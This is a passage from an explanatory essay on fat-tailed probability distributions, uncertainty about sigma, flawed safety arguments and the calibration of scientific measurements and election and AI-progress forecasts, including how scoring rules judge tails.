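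Even so, height is not fat-tailed in the strict sense. A mixture of two Gaussians still has a thin tail, and bones and hearts limit how tall a person can grow. But a Gaussian can describe nearly everyone's height well and still be wrong by a factor of 10¹⁹ about the probability of the record holder's height.

### Maximum entropy

Someone may want a distribution for a quantity but know nothing about the mechanism behind it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 choosing the distribution with the largest entropy among those that fit what the person knows. Entropy here is the average of −ln f(x), where f is the density. It measures how spread out a belief is, so choosing a distribution with lower entropy means assuming something extra.

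When only the mean and variance are known, the density with the most entropy is the Gaussian. To prove this, let f be the Gaussian and g any other density with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of f is a quadratic in x, so its average depends only on the mean and variance and is the same under both densities. The entropy of f therefore exceeds the entropy of g by the average of ln(g/f) under g, which is never negative. At a sigma of 1, the entropy is 1.42 for the Gaussian and 1.22 for the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. Under the maximum-entropy principle, someone who picks the Student-t is claiming to know something beyond the mean and variance, and ought to say what it is.

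The result of the maximum-entropy argument depends on which facts go into it. If a person knows only that the average of ln(1 + x²) is 0.386, the distribution with the largest entropy is the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a sigma of 1. So the principle does not by itself lead to thin tails.

More importantly, people rarely know a variance. The 10 in "100, give or take 10" is usually an estimate from a few observations, or a guess. Even if 10 is the speaker's overall sigma, with their doubts about it already averaged in, they also have opinions about which sigmas are plausible, and those opinions determine the shape of the tail.

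### Averaging over an uncertain sigma

Suppose the speaker thinks there is a 90% chance that sigma is 10, as stated, and a 10% chance that it is really 20. Given either value, the answer is Gaussian. The probability of exceeding 150 is then the average of the two tail probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its sigma is right:

0.9 × P(more than 5 sigma) + 0.1 × P(more than 2.5 sigma) = 0.9 × 0.000000287 + 0.1 × 0.00621 = 0.00062

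This is about 2,170 times the original figure. The odds against an answer above 150 are now about 1,600 to 1, down from 3.5 million to 1. Almost all of the probability comes from the second term, so if the answer exceeds 150, the speaker should be 99.96% sure that sigma was 20.

Such averaging produces a scale mixture. If sigma can take a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum. Part of the increase in the probability of an answer above 150 comes only from the mixture's greater width. The mixture has an overall sigma of 11.4, and a plain Gaussian with that sigma would make such an answer about 20 times as likely as before. The change in shape multiplies the probability by about another 107.

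| Threshold | Gaussian, sigma 10 | With a 10% chance that sigma is 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 0.0228 | 0.0363 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,170 |
| 200 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The speaker barely restores the balance by allowing for a sigma that is too large as well as too small, because a probability already close to zero has little room to fall. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, works out a case equivalent to giving equal weight to sigmas of 8 and 12. Their average is still 10, but the probability of exceeding 140 is 7 times what a sigma of 10 gives. Small symmetrical doubts about sigma raise the tail probability at every threshold more than 1.41 sigma (the square root of 2) above the mean, and lower it at thresholds between the mean and that point.

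Doubt about the centre need not fatten the tails. If the speaker has a Gaussian doubt about the mean, with a standard deviation of 10, the overall belief is still Gaussian but wider, with a sigma of 14.1. Taleb adds that a mixture over both the mean and sigma can have two peaks and a lower kurtosis than a Gaussian.

### How the Student-t arises from a small sample

Gosset's problem of 1908 was a special case of this averaging. He had a few measurements from a Gaussian population and had to estimate its sigma from them. The algebra is easiest with the precision λ, which is 1/σ². Measured from the mean, the Gaussian density is proportional to √λ · exp(−λx²/2). Suppose the belief about λ follows a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) · exp(−bλ). Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of λ gives

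∫ λ^(a−1/2) exp(−λ(b + x²/2)) dλ, which is proportional to (b + x²/2)^(−(a+1/2))

The exponential has become a power, and the result is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom, so its tail exponent is also 2a. Far from the centre, a value as large as x almost always comes from a precision below about 1/x², and the Gamma distribution gives such a precision a probability proportional to x^(−2a).

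With n observations and no other information, the usual Bayesian prior gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in sigma. Updating on the data gives a Gamma distribution with a = (n − 1)/2, and the next observation follows a Student-t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Estimating the mean from the sample also widens the distribution by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). The table shows the probability that the next observation exceeds the sample mean by more than five sample standard deviations.

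| Observations so far | Degrees of freedom | Probability | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.0104 | 95 to 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.00037 | 2,700 to 1 |
| 31 | 30 | 0.0000145 | 69,000 to 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.0000014 | 740,000 to 1 |
| Sigma known exactly | unlimited | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million to 1 |

Many books recommend replacing the Student-t with a Gaussian once there are at least 30 degrees of freedom. Cook, in *Relative error in normal approximations*, finds that the two cumulative probabilities then never differ by more than 0.0053, but the relative error in the far tail is nearly 100%. Even after 101 observations, a 10-sigma event is about 8 million times as likely as it would be if sigma were known. These figures assume that the population is Gaussian, so they reflect only uncertainty about sigma.

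More data gradually remove this kind of fatness, since every observation adds a degree of freedom. Taleb contrasts this with forecasting, where a person guesses sigma for something that has not happened yet and may have no growing sample to correct the guess. Weitzman used the same derivation in his work on climate change.

### Errors on errors

If the speaker's sigma might be 10% out, the figure of 10% is an estimate too. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) start with a sigma that is equally likely to be too low or too high by a proportion ε, which gives σ(1 + ε) and σ(1 − ε). They model doubt about ε by multiplying each of these values by 1 plus or minus a second error, and so on, so n layers of doubt produce 2ⁿ sigmas. The final belief is the average of the Gaussians with these sigmas.

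When the error rate ε is the same at every layer, the variance after n layers is σ²(1 + ε²)ⁿ, which grows without limit as layers are added, however small ε is. Taleb and Cirillo tabulate how many times likelier a large deviation becomes than under the original Gaussian. The captions of their two tables appear to be swapped. The table captioned 1% lists a ratio of 2.74 at 3 sigma after five layers, but working their formula by hand gives 2.75 for a 10% error rate. The ratios below use the corrected labels.

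| Error rate at each layer | Layers | Beyond 3 sigma | Beyond 5 sigma | Beyond 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.02 | 1.155 | 7 |
| 1% | 25 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 3,347 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.74 | 146 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10% | 25 | 8.64 | 5,321 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Twenty-five layers of 10% error raise the variance by only 28%, and widening a Gaussian by that much would make a 5-sigma event about 18 times likelier. The rest of the 5,321-fold increase comes from the change in the distribution's shape. At a 1% error rate, the probability of a 5-sigma event barely changes, so someone with a very well-measured sigma can ignore the regress unless they care about much larger deviations.

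In the alternative case, each error rate is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance settles at 1.23 times its original value. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean settles at 9.88σ⁴, compared with 3σ⁴ for the original Gaussian. Taleb calls this regime fat-tailed but benign, because the average of every power of that distance stays finite.

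That label depends on Taleb and Cirillo's loose use of "fat-tailed" for anything with thicker tails than a Gaussian. In the stricter sense, a scale mixture over a bounded range of sigmas is always thin-tailed, because its tail probability cannot exceed that of a Gaussian with the largest sigma in the range. In the shrinking-error example, no branch has a sigma above 6.7 times the original. After 25 layers of constant 10% error, no branch is above 11 times. So every ratio in the table, including 3.6 × 10¹⁸, comes from a distribution that is thin-tailed in this stricter sense.

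For a Gaussian centred on zero with variance V, the average of exp(tX) is exp(t²V/2). For a mixture of such Gaussians, it is the average of exp(t²V/2) over the possible values of V. By Weitzman's test, the mixture has a fat tail if this average is infinite for every positive t, which happens exactly when the belief about V is itself fat-tailed. Averaging over sigma therefore passes on a fat tail already in the person's beliefs about the variance, but cannot create one if the person is certain the variance is below some limit. In Gosset's case, the fat tail came from a starting belief that allowed sigmas of any size, and a few observations could not rule out the very large ones.

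A Gaussian believer can fairly conclude that "all estimates have errors" does not prove that all tails are fat, let alone that they follow power laws. Taleb and Cirillo's derivation of a power law has a gap. They argue that many small errors multiply to give the precision a lognormal distribution, then replace the lognormal with a Gamma distribution to obtain a Student-t. They call the Gamma a lower bound because the lognormal has the heavier upper tail. But high precision means a small sigma, and large deviations come from precisions near zero, where the lognormal has less weight than the Gamma. The lognormal version still has fat tails, but they eventually fall faster than any power law.

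Whether the doubt about sigma is bounded matters more at greater distances. The mixture with a 10% chance of a doubled sigma is thin-tailed, but it still cuts the odds at 150 by a factor of about 2,170. At 200, the mixture's bounded doubt gives odds of 35 million to 1, while the Student-t's unbounded doubt gives 4,800 to 1. Anyone who wants a reliable figure at that distance has to say how large sigma could be and defend the answer.

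The regress also has to stop somewhere. Taleb accepts this, provided that the person declares the stopping point to be a judgement and not the result of a statistical method. There is a mathematical reason to stop too. With a constant error rate, endless layers of doubt would make the speaker almost certain that the answer was very close to 100, which makes no sense as a belief. This happens because most branches contain about as many reductions as increases, and a 10% increase followed by a 10% reduction leaves sigma 1% smaller. After 1,000 layers, the variance has grown about 21,000-fold, but the typical sigma has shrunk to less than 1% of its starting value.

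Stopping before the first layer of error is also a judgement, and a much stronger one, because it treats the guessed sigma as exact. Adding one layer of 10% error in sigma multiplies the probability of a 5-sigma event by 4.8.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A wrong sigma is only one of the ways a calculation can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the report really gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

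P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the scale mixture's formula with arguments in place of sigmas. Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand if it is. The second term alone is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. That term is a floor, and no refinement of the calculation inside the report can push the total below it.

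Ord and colleagues gather evidence on how often arguments fail. A statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

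"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible failures into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

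Their main example is particle colliders. Critics feared that a collider might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the planet into strange matter, or a black hole that would swallow it. An influential 1999 analysis put the strangelet risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The 2-in-a-billion limit would then hold only if the chance of disaster, given a mistake, was below about one in 1.5 million.

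The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions with cosmic rays, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction in 2005, after the collider had already run for five years. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The example is evidence both that experts miss flaws and that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion.

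Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* records a far lower figure from Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black-hole risk.

 

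Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to the 2017 paper. If the model has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster can be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶.

A safety case can lower the floor by adding independent arguments, because disaster then requires all of them to fail. The black-hole analysis combined three arguments: that any black holes would evaporate at once, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments that share physical theories and authors are not fully independent, so the true gain is smaller.

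Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's probability of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weak point is P(X | not A), for which they concede nobody has a good value. Someone who finds a flaw in a safety argument goes back to the probability they held before reading it, which may already have been very small. If someone's model of a ten-million-ticket lottery is wrong, for example, they still have no reason to think the error favours their ticket, so their chance of winning stays near one in ten million. The floor on the probability is high only when there is some reason to expect the event if the argument fails.

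### Where the weights come from

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in another debate, against longtermists, who hold that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. Some of them defend a disputed claim about the future by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and multiplying by enormous stakes. Thorstad objected in December 2025 that they use this calculation in place of evidence. Anyone can invent other hypotheses with equally large stakes supporting the opposite conclusion. Most specific claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and 1% is a bold figure that needs its own argument.

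Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that his own numbers were only illustrations. He argued that it is a mistake to pick the most credible model and calculate from it alone, since a model with 99% credence does not settle the matter if the other 1% implies something vastly different. Both men can be right, because Chappell describes how to combine models, using the formula for a scale mixture, while Thorstad asks for the evidence behind the weights.

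The 10% chance of a doubled sigma is open to the same challenge. If the weight were one in a million, the probability of exceeding 150 would rise by only 2%. But a Gaussian belief also gives the doubled sigma a weight, which is zero. A 1 in 21,700 chance that sigma is 20 is enough to double the probability of exceeding 150, so to stand by odds of 3.5 million to 1, even to within a factor of two, the speaker must be more than 99.995% sure that sigma is not 20. For a threshold of 200, the chance that sigma is 20 must be smaller than 3 in 10¹⁷. For 130, it can be as large as 2%, so ordinary confidence is enough.

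Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore counts against extreme Gaussian odds at least as much as against the doubter's 10%. It also means that general humility can't justify a particular tail exponent or a particular minimum probability for a risk. Unlike a claim about the distant future, the possibility of a doubled sigma can be checked against past results. Researchers can compare old error bars with later, better measurements and count how often the stated sigma was too small.

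## Error bars and forecasts compared with what happened

Scientists often measure a quantity that someone else has already measured. If the errors are Gaussian and the stated uncertainties are right, the two results should differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in fewer than one in a million comparisons. In practice, they differ by that much 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the field.

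### Repeated measurements

Those percentages come from *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016). Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, with at least five measurements of each. The medical results came from reviews by the Cochrane collaboration, which pools clinical trials, and the particle and nuclear results came from standard reference tables. The rest came from interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or the age of an archaeological sample.

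He compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs, using

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured values and u₁ and u₂ their stated uncertainties, converted to one sigma. For example, 100 ± 3 and 120 ± 4 differ by 20, their combined uncertainty is 5, and z is 4. The percentages below are two-sided, because z ignores which measurement is larger.

| Measurements | z above 1 | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Degrees of freedom of the best-fitting Student-t |
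|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory | 58% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 47% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Gaussian prediction | 32% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹% | unlimited |

Outside the interlaboratory data, the share of differences above 1 is close to the Gaussian prediction. Above 5, even the medical share is about 35,000 times the prediction. A scientist who checked only whether error bars usually overlapped would find them slightly too narrow and miss the much greater excess of large differences.

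Bailey also estimated the scatter of individual measurements, rather than of differences between pairs. His fitted curves for particle physics and medicine give a measurement about a 1% chance of lying more than five stated uncertainties from the centre in a given direction. If "100, give or take 10" were a typical result from either field, the odds against a true value above 150 would be roughly 100 to 1, compared with 616 to 1 for the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 10. The odds from Bailey's curves are shorter because the stated uncertainty describes the middle of the curve, and the standard deviation of such a fat-tailed curve is much larger.

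More careful work had thinner tails. Among stable particles, which are easier to study than other particles, 31% of differences had z above 1, almost exactly the Gaussian prediction, but 0.7% had z above 5, about 12,000 times the Gaussian prediction. The thinnest tails came from six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass, where the best-fitting Student-t had about 10 degrees of freedom. That curve gives z above 5 a probability of 0.05%, nearly a thousand times the Gaussian figure. This probability is an extrapolation, because the group contained only 948 pairs, too few to expect even one such difference. When the same six laboratories did analytical chemistry, such as measuring mercury in salmon, the degrees of freedom fell to about 2.

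Error bars were no more reliable for important quantities. Measurements of seven fundamental constants, including the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, disagreed by more than 5 standard deviations in 7.8% of comparisons. The gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounted for much of the fat tail. Excluding it raised the degrees of freedom of the fitted Student's t-distribution from 1.8 to 3.2, which means thinner tails.

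### What could produce the disagreements

The medical data rule out the simplest explanation, that scientists make all their error bars too small by the same factor. That would widen the Gaussian without changing its shape. To match the 2.0% of differences above 5, the factor would have to be about 2.15. But then 64% of differences would exceed 1, compared with 47% in the data, and only about 3 in a million would exceed 10, compared with 3 in a thousand.

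Assuming that error bars are too small by varying amounts fits much better, since averaging Gaussians of different widths produces a fat tail. Bailey suggests that the amounts vary so widely because researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under changed conditions, which is more likely to reveal a large error than a small one. In his model, each extra independent check adds about one degree of freedom to the final distribution. Two or three degrees of freedom would then mean that most results have had very few independent checks, however many times the team repeated the measurement with the same equipment and assumptions.

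Some of the disagreement between medical trials comes from real differences in what they measured. A vaccine can cause more fevers in one population than in another, and two trials can define a fever differently, so both results may be correct. This matters less to a doctor who wants to know what will happen to the next group of patients, because the error bar is misleading whether or not either trial made an error.

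Publication bias is a fairly weak explanation for the fat tails. Journals prefer striking results, but if errors were Gaussian, a field would have to discard millions of studies for each false 5-sigma result it published. Bias towards expected results probably makes the tails thinner. Physicists' measurements agree better when they appear close together in time, which suggests that recent results influence teams or that teams share the same methods.

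The pairs are not independent. Ten measurements make 45 pairs, and if one measurement is badly wrong, it spoils nine of those pairs, or 20%. The share of bad pairs can therefore be about twice the share of bad measurements, and the 12% for interlaboratory data may mean that only about 6% of the results were far off. Bailey weighted the pairs to limit the influence of quantities measured many times, and he calculated his margins of error by resampling whole quantities. The tails were slightly fatter when he instead compared each measurement with the average for its quantity.

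Blind comparisons address several of these objections. In the interlaboratory studies, no laboratory knew the expected value or the others' results, so nobody could steer towards an accepted answer or withhold a surprising one. Yet these data had the fattest tails of all. The laboratories ranged from national institutes to commercial firms, so differences in skill may explain some of the fatness. Some laboratories also made blunders. One reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

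Such blunders should count as measurement error, because anyone who relies on a published number is exposed to them. Even good laboratories make them. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for the gravitational constant 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about one instrument. Comparisons between measurements can't reveal an error that all of them share, so they may also understate how far results lie from the truth.

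In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old measurements with much more precise later ones, which is closer to a direct test. He applied the same test to forecasts, treating half the distance between the high and low projections as one sigma. The forecasts included United Nations population projections made in 1972 for 1985, and American energy projections for 1990. In the curves he fitted, about 2% of physical measurements and about 15% of the population and energy projections were more than 5 sigma from the true value.

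These tails were roughly exponential, on the border between thin and fat, but Shlyakhter had left out the largest errors. He dropped 31 of 164 countries, physical measurements more than 10 sigma off, and the roughly one quarter of energy projections with errors above 100 sigma. He reasoned that such errors had other causes, such as unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. That may be right, but those causes could also affect anyone planning a power station in 1983. His curve for physics nearly matches Bailey's particle data at 5 sigma. At 10 sigma, it implies that about 0.02% of errors are at least that large, whereas Bailey, who kept the outliers, found 0.4%.

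### Election forecasts and shared error

Donald Trump won the 2016 American presidential election. On election day, the Princeton neuroscientist Sam Wang had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning above 99%, while Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight had put it in the low 70s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016). Wang later gave his election-eve figure as 93%.

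The two forecasters had read the polls in much the same way but disagreed about how large an error the polls could share. If each of 100 polls has a sampling error of 3 points, their average has a sampling error of only 0.3. But if supporters of one candidate are less willing to answer pollsters, the error affects every poll, and averaging does not reduce it. In December 2016, Wang wrote on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, that he had assumed a shared error of less than 1 point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about 4.

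He put the actual shared error at about 2 points in a later letter on the Princeton Election Consortium, though in a comment just after the election he had said 4. He had set the parameter in spring 2016, when it did not seem critical, and by October he thought changing it would be inappropriate. Setting it to 2 points would have cut Clinton's chance from 93% to 68%.

Wang's sigma was too small, and a fatter tail would have made this forecast slightly worse. Wang estimated that Clinton was 1.1 points clear of a tie. Under a Gaussian, that lead and a 93% chance of winning imply a sigma of about 0.75 points, which puts a Trump win only about 1.5 sigma out. A Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same sigma has less probability beyond that point than the Gaussian does, and gives Clinton about a 96% chance.

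Shared error also determines how often upsets occur together. Chance's *Epic Fail?* reports that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. His chance of winning both would have been 3.8% if the two results were independent, but 16.5% if he could win Wisconsin only when he also won Pennsylvania. A forecaster who treats the states as independent can therefore badly misjudge the national result even with accurate probabilities for each state.

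One election is weak evidence about which model was better. Trump's victory was about four times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's 30% forecast as under a 7% one. Votamatic had given him 12% (*The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, 2016), so the result favours FiveThirtyEight over that model by only 2.5 to 1. The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that the available data are too few to support election forecasters' claims of skill.

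FiveThirtyEight deliberately used wide tails in its 2020 election forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had helped build a rival model for *The Economist*, objected to how it did so. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), he downloaded the site's 40,000 simulated elections and looked at what else happened in the rare ones where Trump won a safely Democratic state.

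| If Trump wins | His chance in | Falls or rises from | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% |

A Trump victory in New Jersey would almost certainly have meant that the polls were wrong everywhere or that opinion had swung nationally. It should have raised his chance of winning Alaska and made a win in Pennsylvania nearly certain. A 1% chance in New Jersey corresponds to about 400 of the 40,000 simulations, which is enough to estimate the Alaska figure to within a few percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the pattern.

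Gelman suspected that the site had added separate fat-tailed errors to each state and had also set the correlations between states too low, in some cases below zero. Nearly independent errors largely cancel in the national total, so the modellers would have needed very wide errors in each state to get a sensible national range. Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that Gelman's examples were "more debatable than wrong". The Mississippi figure is hard to defend on those grounds. The model had fat tails for individual states, but in its extreme simulated elections the large state errors were mostly unrelated to one another.

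Gelman's own model, which used Gaussian errors, had the opposite weakness. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that when he and his colleagues tested it on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, nearly 10% of state results fell outside its 95% intervals, and a couple were off by 3 or 4 sigma. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* reports that they had tried a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom when Biden's chance was about 85% and found little difference, but that the shape of the tail began to matter as his chance rose towards 95%. In *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman judged that his model had been overconfident and that FiveThirtyEight's, despite its faults, had not.

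### Forecasting tournaments and AI

Election models publish a full distribution, but human forecasters often give only a single probability or a best guess, which makes it harder to tell why they were wrong. If the outcome was far from what they expected, their median may have been in the wrong place, their range too narrow, or their tail too thin for a distribution of that width.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but in 2025 the institute scored forecasts on questions whose outcomes were known. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability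 of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%.

One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but an AI system did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6%. A Gaussian also gives 2.3% to an event beyond 2 sigma, while the Student-t gives 2.0%. As with Wang's forecast, a fatter tail with the same median and sigma would not have raised the superforecasters' probability, but an earlier median or a wider range would have.

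In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters had also underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

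Errors mostly in one direction suggest that the medians were misplaced, but we can't tell from them whether the tails were also too thin. A forecaster whose best guess is a benchmark score of 32% could put the chance of a score above 90% at 20% or at one in a million. Forecasters will also be wrong about many benchmarks at once if AI progresses faster than expected, so dozens of misses may amount to only a few independent ones. To test the tails, we would need forecasters to give ranges on many questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

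For very small probabilities, the way researchers ask the question can affect the answer more than the forecaster's opinion does. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others answered on a scale of odds that included examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than the Gaussian and the Student-t differ at 5 sigma. Neither median is good evidence of what the public believes about extinction or of how likely extinction is.

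### Scoring a forecast's tail

A scoring rule penalises a forecast according to the outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score is proper, and its penalty is −ln f(x), where f(x) is the density the forecast gave to the outcome x.

| Outcome, in sigmas from the mean | Gaussian penalty | Student-t penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
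| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

If the Gaussian is correct, using the Student-t instead worsens this score by an average of 0.10 per forecast. On a single 10-sigma surprise, the Student-t would score 41 better than the Gaussian, enough to offset that loss over about 400 forecasts.

The continuous ranked probability score, another popular proper score, gives a different result. It is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. For a 10-sigma surprise, the Gaussian scores 9.44 and the Student-t 9.52, so the Gaussian forecaster does slightly better. The score depends mainly on how far away the outcome was, and hardly at all on whether the forecast made it a one-in-5,000 event or a practical impossibility.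 Rankings of forecasters on extreme events can therefore depend on the score, so it is worth checking which one was used.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The public tends to examine forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake at L'Aquila killed 309 people, though an appeals court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts this way rewards bad forecasting.

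Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and the size of the noise. An "extremist" knew both too but always added 2.5 sigma to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average logarithmic penalty was 1.22 and the extremist's was 5.90. When only the largest 5% of outcomes were kept, the extremist had the lower penalty, 1.88 against 2.30. In data on American growth and inflation, restricting the test to extreme quarters likewise made the best model look poor.

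A forecaster who expects to be judged only after a disaster benefits from exaggerating the risk. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks the exaggeration unless the disaster happens, and then the forecaster gets the credit. People who praise someone for having "predicted the crash" should therefore ask how many other crashes that person predicted. Evaluators can safely sort cases by forecast, for example by collecting every occasion on which someone gave a 10% chance of a recession and counting how many recessions followed.

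Statisticians have also designed proper scores that give extra weight to the tail. But if no outcome in the sample passes the chosen threshold, the forecaster who gave the tail the least probability gets the best score. A short record without extremes therefore favours thin-tailed forecasts, just as a disaster favours forecasters who exaggerate the risk. In one simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the outcomes came from a fat-tailed distribution, yet the tests increasingly favoured the Gaussian as the threshold rose.

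### Why no score can measure the tail exponent

Even with unlimited data, a forecast's average score is not a reliable way to tell a thin tail from a fat one. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this for every proper scoring rule, under mild conditions, in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

Their argument supposes that outcomes are Gaussian and that a forecaster mixes two distributions, giving the Gaussian a weight of 999,999 in a million and the Student-t the remaining one in a million. Far enough out, nearly all of the mixture's density comes from the Student-t, so the forecast has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3. But its density is everywhere at least 0.999999 times the Gaussian density, so the forecaster's expected logarithmic penalty rises by at most about a millionth. The mixture makes a 10-sigma event more than 10 trillion times as likely as the Gaussian does.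 Reducing the Student-t's weight can bring the expected scores arbitrarily close together while the tail exponent stays at 3.

Asking forecasters for only the tail exponent does not help, because no scoring rule can always give the correct exponent the best expected score. If outcomes come from a Gaussian mixed with a tiny weight of a Student-t with tail exponent 3, the correct answer is 3. But a rule that rewards the correct answer for purely Gaussian outcomes would still give a thin-tailed answer a better score here, because the tiny weight barely changes the expected scores. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same problem applies to the shape parameter of extreme value theory and to any other number that ranks distributions by how fat their tails are.

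The proof concerns the limit, but most decisions depend on some particular high value, and forecasts of such values can be tested. A forecaster can state the level that the outcome should exceed 1% of the time, and a proper score exists for that forecast. Testing tails in practice requires many outcomes, however. Under the Student-t, an event beyond 5 sigma has a probability of 0.16%, so we would expect five such events in about 3,100 independent outcomes. Bailey had enough data for such a count, but forecasters of elections, wars and new technologies do not.

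### Whether it happens and how bad it is

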